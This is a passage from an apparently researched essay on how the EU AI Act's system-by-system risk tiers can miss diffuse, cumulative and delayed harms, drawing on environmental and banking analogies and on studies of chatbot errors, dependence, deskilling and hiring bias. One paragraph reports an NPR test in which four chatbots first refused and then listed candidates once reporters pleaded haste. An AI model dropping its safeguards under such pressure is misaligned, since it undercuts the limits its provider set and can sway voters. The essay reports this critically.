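The same year, the computer scientist Marc Hauer and colleagues published a similar exercise. They worked with experts in computer science and law to classify AI products and projects from a German database, and found that the Commission's 2021 proposal would have regulated only about 30% of them. They, too, often could not tell whether a provision applied.

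These figures don't show how many systems are high-risk today. Neither sample was representative, and both studies came out before the law was final, including its Article 6(3) exemption. The 2026 amendment has since narrowed the definition of a safety component, which should remove some systems from the high-risk tier. The draft guidelines would also settle some doubtful employment cases, for instance by clarifying that having a human recruiter at the end of the process is not enough to keep a system out of the tier.

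The 40% is still evidence that the test is hard to apply, and the Commission evidently agrees that companies need help, since its draft runs to 451 numbered paragraphs. The shares also don't reflect how many people each system reaches. A program used by one school counts the same as a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people.

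## Why harms that add up can escape case-by-case assessment

Diffuse harm is small for each person but spread over very many people. The number of people an AI system reaches therefore matters, because a loss too small to complain about can be large in total when millions of people suffer it. Cumulative harm becomes serious only when added up over many uses, many systems or long periods. Delayed harm appears long after the use that caused it. Each of these harms can occur without the others.

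| Kind of harm | Example without the other two |
|---|---|
| Diffuse | A faulty update to a payment program overcharges two million customers by one euro on a single afternoon |
| Cumulative | A woman applies for twenty jobs in a month, and twenty hiring programs reject her because of the same error |
| Delayed | A program that reads medical scans misses a small tumour, and the patient falls ill four years later |

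The overcharge comes from one event, and customers can see it on their next statement. The job applicant suffers a serious loss within weeks, though any one rejection would have mattered little. The patient is gravely harmed by one use of one system. Many real harms are mixtures. Lead in petrol was all three, because millions of cars each emitted a little of it for decades, and it slightly lowered the intelligence of a great many children, with effects that lasted into adulthood.

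These definitions concern how harm spreads over people, causes and time. Smuha's distinction between individual, collective and societal harm concerns whose interest suffers.

### One farm or a thousand

A farmer who rinses a little effluent into a river when cleaning the milking parlour poses a very low risk, but Black and Baldwin point out in their two-part 2012 article that the same practice on thousands of farms poses a huge risk.

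Suppose a river can absorb 100 kilograms of effluent a day before its trout start to die, and each of 1,000 farms releases 0.2 kilograms a day. An inspector who visits any one farm will correctly report that it uses 0.2% of what the river can absorb, but together the farms release 200 kilograms a day, twice the limit. No trout die from the effluent until the 501st farm starts releasing it, so an agency could watch the practice spread for years without seeing any damage.

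Black and Baldwin call a regulator's choice of what to group together "bundling". If the regulator bundles risks by site, it sees 1,000 minor risks, but if it bundles them by activity, it sees one serious risk from cleaning milking parlours.

Grouping by activity has drawbacks too. Environmental law in Britain and Ireland is mostly organised that way, so separate teams for air, water and waste might visit the same farm several times a year. When Britain's Health and Safety Executive began to organise inspections by topic, its inspectors were unsure what to do about dangers they noticed outside the topic. An agency that inspects only one activity may miss serious dangers elsewhere on the same site.

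Black and Baldwin also divide low risks into four types. An inherently low risk comes from an activity that could not do intolerable harm even if nobody controlled it. A net low risk comes from a more dangerous activity that good management keeps under control. Each of these can be either stable or liable to change or accumulate before the regulator next reviews its strategy. The AI examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from Black and Baldwin.

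| Type of low risk | Possible AI example |
|---|---|
| Inherent and stable | An app that suggests names for a cat |
| Net and stable | A chatbot with well-tested safeguards against dangerous medical advice |
| Inherent, but may change or accumulate | A news summariser that makes small mistakes |
| Net, but may change or accumulate | A companion chatbot that its provider currently trains not to cling to users |

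All four examples would normally fall below the AI Act's high-risk tier. The Act imposes transparency duties on some of them, including the two chatbots, but it does not distinguish stable low risks from those that may change or accumulate. An agency using Black and Baldwin's types would leave the cat app alone and monitor the summariser and the companion.

Low risks are hard to monitor because agencies are meant to spend little on them under risk-based regulation. Field officers in the British and Irish environmental agencies told Black and Baldwin that they often learned of a changed risk from a complaint. Complaints help when, as Black and Baldwin put it, the water has turned purple, but they are nearly useless for diffuse pollution, which is hard for anyone to detect.

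### Ireland's septic tanks

A septic tank collects the waste water of a house without a sewer connection and lets it drain into the ground. According to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 29 October 2009*, Irish law prohibited water pollution, but regulations from 1978 exempted a septic tank's domestic sewage if no more than five cubic metres a day drained into an aquifer.

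The limit applied to each tank separately. A household that produces about half a cubic metre a day is at a tenth of the limit. Ireland told the Court that it had 400,000 scattered rural dwellings. At that rate, they would together discharge about 200,000 cubic metres a day.

The European Commission came across the problem while pursuing a complaint about the smell from an urban treatment plant. It took Ireland to court in 2008 for failing to put the EU's waste directive into national law. Ireland replied that its existing laws were enough and that the Commission had not proved a link between septic tanks and polluted groundwater.

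The Court ruled against Ireland, except for County Cavan, which already required every tank to be inspected at least once every seven years. According to the Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *background note from water advisory unit* (2022), the Court particularly noted the lack of a proper inspection system elsewhere. The directive applied to "any holder of waste", however small. The case was about whether Irish law gave the protection the directive required, so the Commission did not have to trace polluted water to any particular tank.

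Ireland was slow to comply, and in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 19 December 2012*, the CJEU imposed a penalty of 12,000 euros for each further day of delay. The Commission had argued that the large number of tanks made the breach more serious. The Irish Times' *State fined for environment breaches* reports that Ireland also had to pay a 2 million euro lump sum, and that the Court heard discharges from the tanks had contributed to microbial pollution of groundwater.

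Nobody seems to know exactly how much damage the tanks did. The Irish Examiner's *Ireland fined €2m by EU over its failure to regulate septic tanks* mentions an estimate of up to 500 million euros a year in health and environmental costs, but that figure also covers Ireland's separate failure to require enough environmental impact assessments.

Ireland has since created a national register of tanks and an inspection plan. The London School of Economics credits Black and Baldwin's research with helping the Irish Environmental Protection Agency develop the plan, though it was also their employer. The register let the authorities count the tanks, whereas under the old exemption they had no need to know where most of them were.

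### Checking banks one at a time

The harms from farms and septic tanks simply add up, but banks can also make each other's risks worse. Before the financial crisis of 2007–9, supervisors checked banks one by one while the banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and sold them to investors around the world. This concentrated risk and tied the institutions together, so that trouble in one place could bring down others. Black and Baldwin explain in their 2010 article that regulators had thought it spread the risk and made the financial system safer.

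Suppose ten banks each plan to raise cash in an emergency by selling the same kind of security. Any one of them could do this easily, so a supervisor who checks the plans one by one will approve them all. But if all ten banks sell in the same week, the price collapses and all ten plans fail.

Black and Baldwin conclude that supervisors need to examine how the wider economy could damage a bank and how the bank could damage the rest of the system. Besides bank-by-bank supervision, they blame political pressure to regulate with a "light touch" and financial products that regulators lacked the expertise to evaluate. Even a supervisor who fully understood the connections between banks would have needed political support to act on that knowledge.

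### An argument about the AI Act

The farms, the tanks and the banks suggest an argument against the AI Act's design:

1. The Act assesses each AI system separately, according to its purpose.
2. Some harms arise only across many systems, many uses or many years.
3. Such harms therefore appear in no single assessment.
4. Nothing else in the Act counts them.

If all four premises are true, the Act misses these harms.

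The first premise is accurate for providers, since each must manage the risks of its own high-risk system, but it is less accurate for the high-risk list. For example, legislators listed the sorting of job applications as a use, regardless of who makes the program. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes the Act as combining an abstract assessment by legislators and the Commission with a concrete one by companies. In the abstract assessment, legislators and the Commission can take account of thousands of systems at once, and when the Commission considers adding a use, it must look at how widely people use such systems.

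Even so, the list treats each use separately. If AI systems put a man at a slight disadvantage when he looks for work, applies for a loan and buys health insurance, he may be much worse off overall. Each disadvantage falls under a different entry on the list and comes from a different provider's system.

Arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose ten employers each use a program that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same program, and it makes the same mistake about an applicant every time, the chance is 10%. In that case, out of 10,000 good applicants who apply to all ten employers, about 1,000 would get no interviews.

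A test at any one of these employers would find an error rate of 10% in both situations. The extra harm comes entirely from the mistakes coinciding. A provider that supplied all ten employers could detect this pattern. But if ten providers each built a program on the same language model and inherited the same error from it, none of them could detect it from its own data.

The second premise fits diffuse harm less well, because one popular system can cause such harm alone. Its provider could find the harm by adding up the effects on all its users. Whether the harm looks serious depends on which probability the provider uses, and the Act's definition of risk does not specify one. Gasiola and colleagues contrast the probability that a particular interaction causes harm with the probability that at least one interaction does so during the year.

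If each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a provider can call the probability tiny. But if the same chatbot has ten million conversations a year, the provider should expect about ten harmful ones, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. Gasiola and colleagues make the same point about social media, where one post may affect a user's mood very slightly but thousands may damage the user's mental health.

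Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could engage in "risk hacking" by choosing whichever interpretation of probability makes their system look safest. A company could collect very little data, observe no harm, and then report that the probability of harm is zero. The researchers recommend estimating the probability under several interpretations. The Commission could ask for this in guidance, without adding a risk tier or lengthening the Act's lists.

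Delayed harm may also show up in the assessment of a single system, since the provider of a high-risk system must keep monitoring it after sale. But tracking how a CV-scoring program affects wider society is expensive, especially for a small company, and in the first years there may be nothing to observe. Until there is better evidence, a provider can assume that the harm is fairly likely or that it is unlikely, depending on how cautious the provider is.

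The third premise therefore holds for harms that arise across several providers' systems, but it is too strong for harms that one provider could find by considering all its users together or monitoring for long enough. However, for systems outside the high-risk tier, the Act usually doesn't require a risk assessment that could identify either kind of harm.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the rest of the law. The ban on manipulation can cover some cumulative harm, and the Act has separate rules on systemic risk from the most capable general-purpose models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the definition of systemic risk may exclude dangers that less advanced models also pose. Other EU laws may cover what the AI Act leaves out, but that would defend EU law as a whole rather than the Act.

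### A general assistant and an exam-marking system

An invented example shows how much the comparison of harms depends on what one adds up. A general assistant has 300 million users, and its provider has clearly excluded all high-risk uses. Each year, 0.2% of users lose 50 euros because the assistant makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong deadline for returning a purchase. An exam-marking system grades 20,000 students a year and wrongly fails 1% of them, who each lose 20,000 euros because they start work a year late.

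| | General assistant | Exam-marking system |
|---|---|---|
| People using it or graded by it | 300,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Yearly chance of harm | 0.2% | 1% |
| People harmed each year | 600,000 | 200 |
| Loss for each person harmed | €50 | €20,000 |
| Total yearly loss | €30 million | €4 million |
| Average loss over everyone in the first row | €0.10 | €200 |
| High-risk under the Act? | No | Yes |

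The assistant does 7.5 times as much damage in total, but the exam-marking system is 2,000 times as dangerous for the average person. The Act's classification follows the danger to the average person much more closely than the total damage.

One explanation, from Gasiola and colleagues, is that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator considers how grave a harm would be and looks at its probability only if the harm is grave enough. A lost year passes this test but a loss of 50 euros does not, so the regulator never considers how many people suffer it. The Act does not lay down this method, and its criteria for adding new uses include the number of people affected. But their interpretation fits the existing list of uses well.

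A good reason to put severity first is that multiplying probability by severity can make a very unlikely disaster look like a minor risk, and most people would not want a regulator to treat it as one. But putting severity first can overlook harms that are common and small.

The comparison also depends on the assumed rate of harm. If the assistant harmed fewer than about 0.027% of its users, its total would fall below that of the exam-marking system. A provider that has never looked for such losses would not know whether the true figure was 0.2% or 0.02%. The result also depends on whether systems are assessed individually or together. If eight companies sold exam-marking systems like this one, their combined losses would be 32 million euros, slightly more than the assistant's. A legislator comparing exam marking as a whole with a single assistant could reasonably put exam marking first.

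### Do small losses add up to a grave one?

Many people would rather prevent 200 students from losing a year than save 600,000 people 50 euros each, even though the second group loses more money in total. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a man who is trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no single viewer's complaint compares with his.

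Part of this argument is compatible with adding up small losses. A euro usually matters more to someone losing 20,000 euros than to someone losing 50. In the invented example, the exam-marking system is worse overall if each euro a student loses counts more than 7.5 times as much as a euro an assistant user loses. That weight is plausible, so even people who think small losses add up can defend the Act's ranking. But it doesn't justify ignoring the assistant, especially as some of the 600,000 users will have needed the 50 euros for food.

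Scanlon's argument has little force against cumulative harm, because each victim of such harm may lose a great deal. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. When they have all done so, every victim is in agony, yet no single torturer has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Parfit concludes that each torturer still acts wrongly, because each knows that together they cause terrible suffering.

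An applicant rejected by twenty hiring programs is in a similar position to one of these victims. Her loss is clearly serious on its own. The providers are less blameworthy than the torturers, because they want to help employers and may not know that their programs share an error. Still, a regulator can require companies to look for such errors without accusing anyone of wickedness.

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg discusses what the state should do about "accumulative harms". The exhaust from one car hurts nobody, but the exhaust from a million cars can make a city's air dangerous. The state has no reason to stop any driver if it considers each one separately, but if it bans driving because the total is harmful, people can't get to work. Feinberg argues that the state has to decide how much pollution to allow and then divide that amount among the polluters,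 taking account of fairness and how useful their activities are.

A risk assessment of one car, or one AI system, can't by itself establish how much harm is acceptable. The acceptable amount of error in one hiring program depends partly on how many other programs make the same error, and the program's provider can't control that number. Someone with authority over all the providers has to set the limit.

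### Benefits add up too

If a regulator adds up small losses, it should also add up small benefits. Suppose each of the assistant's 300 million users saves time worth only 5 euros a year. The total benefit is 1.5 billion euros, fifty times the loss. Duties that made the assistant much slower or more expensive could then do more harm than good.

Once an AI system is in a risk tier, the Act has no general procedure for comparing what millions of people gain from it with what others lose. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) exaggerates, however, in criticising the Act for having no mechanism to assess AI's benefits to society alongside its risks. The Commission must consider a system's benefits before it adds a new use to the high-risk list. Gasiola and colleagues also see a weighing of benefits in the exceptions to the bans, such as the one that allows emotion recognition at work for medical or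 safety reasons.

A large total benefit is a good argument against banning the assistant but not against correcting its mistakes, since users could keep the saved time and lose less money. The argument against correction is even weaker when the benefits and harms fall on different people. For example, employers who save time with a hiring program do not compensate the applicants it wrongly rejects.

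A diffuse harm may also be cheap to reduce when one company causes it. Black and Baldwin's 2010 article compares two imaginary firms. Millco poses 80 units of risk, and spending £5,000 on regulating it would cut that to 20. Scatterco poses 90 units, and the same money would cut that only to 70. A regulator that always starts with the biggest risk would spend the money on Scatterco and remove only a third as much risk. The assistant resembles Millco, because a single update could reach all 300 million users. If a fix costing 1 million euros prevented half of their losses, it would save them 15 million euros a year.

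### Who caused it?

When a thousand farms release effluent and the trout die, no single farmer killed the fish in the ordinary sense. *Regulatory Intervention* (Nelson, 2025), a chapter on laws against cumulative environmental harm, finds that uncertainty about how to divide responsibility among many contributors can prevent governments from acting. Each contributor can also argue that stopping would make no difference while the others carry on. Exempting very small contributions is sensible case by case, but the exempted contributions can add up to serious harm.

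Rules for future conduct do not require proof of who caused what harm, unlike a victim's claim for compensation. Ireland's argument that nobody had proved a link between septic tanks and polluted groundwater failed because EU law already required everyone to dispose of waste safely. A legislator can likewise require all providers of hiring programs to test for the same error without knowing which program kept which applicant from getting a job.

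But a legislator does need reason to believe that the programs as a group do harm, and this is harder to establish for AI than for sewage. An environmental agency can test the water below a group of farms or houses for known pollutants. If older people in a city find it harder to get work, the cause could be hiring programs, a weak economy, employers' own prejudices or the closure of a large factory. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know which employers use which programs and whom those programs reject, and the companies hold most of that information.

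## Documented diffuse harms and the tier each falls in

Looking at past incidents is one way to check whether the AI Act's upper tiers contain the systems that do harm. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, most of them from the news. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to assign each incident in the database to one of the Act's four tiers. The model puts 5% of the incidents in the banned tier and 26% in the high-risk tier, so roughly seven in ten fall outside both.

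That doesn't mean the Act misses 70% of the harm. The most common type of system in the data generates deepfake videos, and many of the incidents are frauds. A deepfake scam that empties a pensioner's bank account has an identifiable victim, so it is a poor example of diffuse harm. The percentages also change between versions of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. An earlier version put 3% of incidents in the banned tier and 35% in the high-risk tier. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes how he built the tool and blames some of its errors on thin or inconsistent reports.

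Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with a much larger collection. In *RiskNet*, they grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents and trained language models to assign the Act's tiers. The best model chose the right tier for only 54% of the incidents that experts had already labelled, probably in part because the tier depends on what the provider says a system is for, which news stories seldom mention.

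### Why incident databases under-record slow harms

Incident databases collect events. The AI Incident Database collects cases with an "alleged harm or near harm event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). AIAAIC, another collection, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). The gradual loss of a skill over five years is not sudden, and it may never become news.

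RiskNet shows how much such a rule can exclude. It counts a report as an incident only if the report names someone involved, an AI system, a type of incident, and a time or place. Zhang's team needs these details to tell whether two articles are about the same event. In a test sample of 2,000 articles about AI, 600 concerned its risks, and 407 of those discussed a risk without describing a concrete event. An article about doctors gradually losing their skills would normally fall into this last group.

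Incident records may capture little of a slow harm beyond the event it ends in. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 reported incidents involving children, including the death by suicide of a fourteen-year-old boy who had talked to a companion chatbot for months. It records the harm as loss of life and the boy's growing reliance on the chatbot as the cause. This method is reasonable, but a teenager who becomes just as dependent and survives will probably not appear in the data, because no journalist or court will hear about the case.

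*A pragmatic classification framework* treats the databases as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. For slow harms, that lower bound may be close to zero. Official reports won't supply the missing cases either, because only providers of high-risk systems have to file them. Better evidence comes from researchers who look for a particular harm by testing answers, following users or comparing groups.

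### Wrong answers on news and voting

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

| Significant problem | Share of answers |
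|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing, such as a link that does not support the claim | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The 45% is easy to misread because it includes answers that may be true but have a bad link. Even so, one in five answers had a significant accuracy problem. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. The rate also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

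The raters worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers, and they didn't measure how often people find similar errors in search results or newspapers. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% on the BBC's own questions between its first round of testing and this one, so the 2025 figures probably overstate the error rate of current models.

More recent evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report on a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what voters type. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact.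 The testers judged that 5.9% of all these answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. McQue (2026) includes the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an article for the American broadcaster NPR. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its interface for developers, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had compared the two interfaces and found similar results.

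Other tests produced higher figures. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Errors were common in all of the tests, and the gap between 14% and 36% is partly due to differences in which questions the testers asked and what they counted as an error.

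None of these tests counted voters who missed a deadline or readers who came away believing something false. Some people check the official website, so a wrong answer doesn't always cause harm. There is therefore strong evidence that the products make many mistakes, but only weak evidence of how much damage those mistakes do.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, explain why small mistakes might still matter. They use the term "careless speech" for answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each answer may do little harm, but they expect the errors to degrade shared knowledge over time, and they want the law to require providers to reduce careless speech. Their article makes a legal argument and does not measure the long-term harm. Testing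 their prediction would mean tracking people's beliefs for years. The broadcasters' and voting tests support their premise that such answers are common, but not their prediction.

A general chatbot whose provider has properly excluded high-risk uses is in the transparency tier, where the Act does not require accuracy. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Act only encourages providers of such systems to adopt voluntary codes. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, the transparency rules are therefore still met as long as she knew that a machine was answering.

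Annex III lists systems meant to influence how people vote, but a provider whose chatbot answers questions about deadlines has no such purpose. McQue's article also describes NPR's own test, in which reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for in races in New York. All five declined at first, but four later produced lists of candidates, in most cases after the reporters said the voter was in a hurry. These lists could influence a voter, but the chatbots would probably still not be high-risk, because their makers meant them to refuse.

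### Companionship and dependence

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the largest experiment on chatbots and loneliness (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

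People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers randomised the voice and the topic, not the amount of use. Someone whose friends moved away that month might have become lonelier first and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

The comparisons based on random assignment are less alarming. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but slightly less dependent. The voice versions were linked to less loneliness and dependence than text, though this advantage shrank with heavy use. Average loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, but every participant used a chatbot, so the fall could have had other causes, such as holidays or the season.

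The experiment provides little evidence about committed users of companion apps. Participants averaged just over five minutes of use a day, the heaviest user averaged about 28, and more than 70% had never used a companion chatbot. The experiment also lasted only four weeks, so it could not detect a harm that takes two years to develop. It does show, however, that a provider can study these effects if it wants to.

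Surveys reach more people but provide even weaker evidence about causes. Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people have more reason to seek a friend in an app, so the same correlation would appear even if the app did no harm or helped a little. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so chatbots probably haven't replaced friends for most young people.

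Individual tragedies show that the harm can be grave, but not how common it is. Discussing the fourteen-year-old's case, Jiao and colleagues point out that a relationship with a chatbot can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. They recommend testing long conversations rather than single answers, letting parents see how a child uses the chatbot, and requiring providers to bring in help when a user mentions self-harm.

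The AI Act requires none of these measures for an ordinary text companion, which is in the transparency tier. The bans on manipulating people and exploiting the vulnerable could apply in a bad case, but an authority would have to prove that significant harm had occurred or was likely. Telling lonely users that their companion is a machine probably won't help much, because most users already know. If companions were high-risk, their providers would have to look for foreseeable risks to users' health and keep collecting data after sale. None of the eight areas in Annex III obviously includes companionship, so Parliament and the Council would probably have to change the law first.

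### Loss of skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. If doctors come to depend on the marks, they may look less carefully when the program is off.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of deskilling in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If using AI caused the whole drop, about 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 examined without it would learn that they had an adenoma.

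The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this an early signal. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. For instance, a centre might start using the program for its most worrying cases and examine easier ones without it, which would lower the second figure even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, as a rough substitute for examinations that found an adenoma.

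| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. But the trial was too small to rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the seven newer doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that learning with AI even improved trainees' later work, though they studied only six doctors.

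Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore a plausible harm with mixed evidence. Nobody has yet counted any resulting cancers, which would take years to appear.

The program is almost certainly high-risk because it is a medical device, and EU law normally requires an outside body to certify software that informs a diagnosis. The duties for high-risk devices begin in August 2028.

Those duties might not reveal a loss of skill. The provider must look for known and foreseeable risks to health, and since the Polish study it would struggle to argue that deskilling is unforeseeable. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or adequate technical information. A provider could meet this requirement by advising hospitals to have their doctors regularly perform colonoscopies without AI. It could also argue that keeping doctors in practice is the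 hospital's job.

The Act's rules on human oversight mention "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These rules cover how a doctor uses the program, but deskilling appears in work done without it. Monitoring after sale has a similar limit. The provider must collect data on how its system performs, but the Polish drop occurred in examinations that didn't use the system, and the records of those examinations are held by hospitals and national registries. The Act could lead a careful provider to discover the harm, but a provider could comply without looking for it.

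Deskilling also weakens a safeguard the Act relies on. A doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas is less able to notice when the program misses one.

The evidence that a system in a lower tier can reduce learning is firmer. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

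The experiment covered only a few lessons, so it cannot show the effects of years of such practice. But random assignment makes it much stronger evidence of causation than the Polish study. Annex III lists systems that evaluate students or decide which school they may attend, and a general chatbot that helps with homework does neither. The Act therefore places stricter duties on the system with weaker evidence of skill loss.

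### Sameness in writing and ideas

Wachter and her co-authors also expect language models to make knowledge more uniform. Experiments on writing have found a similar effect on a small scale. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories, some of whom could get ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better and more creative, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But these stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

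No writer in this experiment was worse off. A provider that tested its program on one writer at a time would see improvement and miss the loss of variety, which appears only when someone compares the stories. If sameness is a harm, it is the clearest example of one that case-by-case assessment can't find.

Sameness can also affect some groups more than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write short texts on subjects such as food and festivals. Some of the time, a language model suggested how their sentences might continue. With the suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans', and the Americans saved more time than the Indians did. An Indian writer describing a festival might accept a phrase better suited to Christmas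 because pressing a key is quicker than typing.

Switching to another company's model may not restore the variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models 50 times each for a metaphor about time. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver.

These experiments show convincingly that AI help can make texts more alike in a laboratory, but not that literature, science or public debate has become poorer as a result. People who write with AI also read other books, argue with friends and rewrite the AI's suggestions. Some sameness is useful too, as with standard spelling or a clear format for medical letters. The Indian writers' texts give the strongest grounds for concern, because the harm falls on an identifiable group whose way of writing becomes less visible.

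A general writing assistant is normally in the transparency tier. The machine-readable marks on its output might help researchers estimate how much of the text on the internet comes from AI. The marking rule exempts tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user wrote, so a program that suggests the next few words may be exempt. Marking also doesn't make the text more varied, and it is hard to say what duty would do that. A provider can't require its customers to have different ideas, though it could test whether its model gives everyone the same ones.

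### Hiring tools used by many employers

Bias in hiring programs is also a diffuse harm when a program slightly lowers the chances of many thousands of applicants. It is the clearest case of a diffuse harm that the Act's list of high-risk uses covers.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five language models score about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names. The models tended to give women higher scores and Black men lower scores than other candidates with similar qualifications. The researchers estimate that these gaps could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Across a large group of applicants, many people could miss out on jobs as a result.

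Random assignment shows that the names caused the gaps, but it is less clear how far the result applies to commercial hiring programs, which may use other models, instructions and safeguards. The direction of the bias also varies. In a 2024 study of CV screening, Wilson and Caliskan found that the models they tested favoured men's names over women's. A provider therefore has to test its own product rather than rely on research about another company's model.

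A lawsuit against the American software company Workday suggests how widely one program's errors could spread. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination by age, race and disability. In May 2025 a federal court let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40, without deciding whether the software had discriminated. According to that order, Workday had stated that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Most of those rejections must have had ordinary reasons, such as too many applicants for one job, but a bias affecting only one in a thousand would account for 1.1 million.

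Employers can't rely on recruiters alone to correct a biased program. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, some of them with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, the participants chose candidates of different races equally often. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time. No real jobs were at stake in the experiment, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee may be more careful.

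From December 2027, providers will also have to check their training data for bias and monitor their programs after sale. A provider could find a gap of two percentage points by sending the same CV through its program thousands of times under different names. This test costs little, and a market surveillance authority could repeat it.

The coverage has limits, since a provider need not compare its program's errors with those of competitors, and an unchanged older program can stay exempt for years. Still, classification by intended purpose can catch some diffuse harms. Hiring bias is on the list because one unfair rejection is a familiar wrong to one person, and the test that protects that person can also protect a million others. But a single wrong answer about the news, an extra hour with an AI companion or a slightly more conventional story seldom wrongs anyone enough to put the system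 on such a list.

Only the colonoscopy and hiring programs in the table below are high-risk.

| Case | Evidence | Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on news and voting | Strong that errors are common; weak on the effects on readers and voters | Transparency | Tell users it is a machine; mark AI output |
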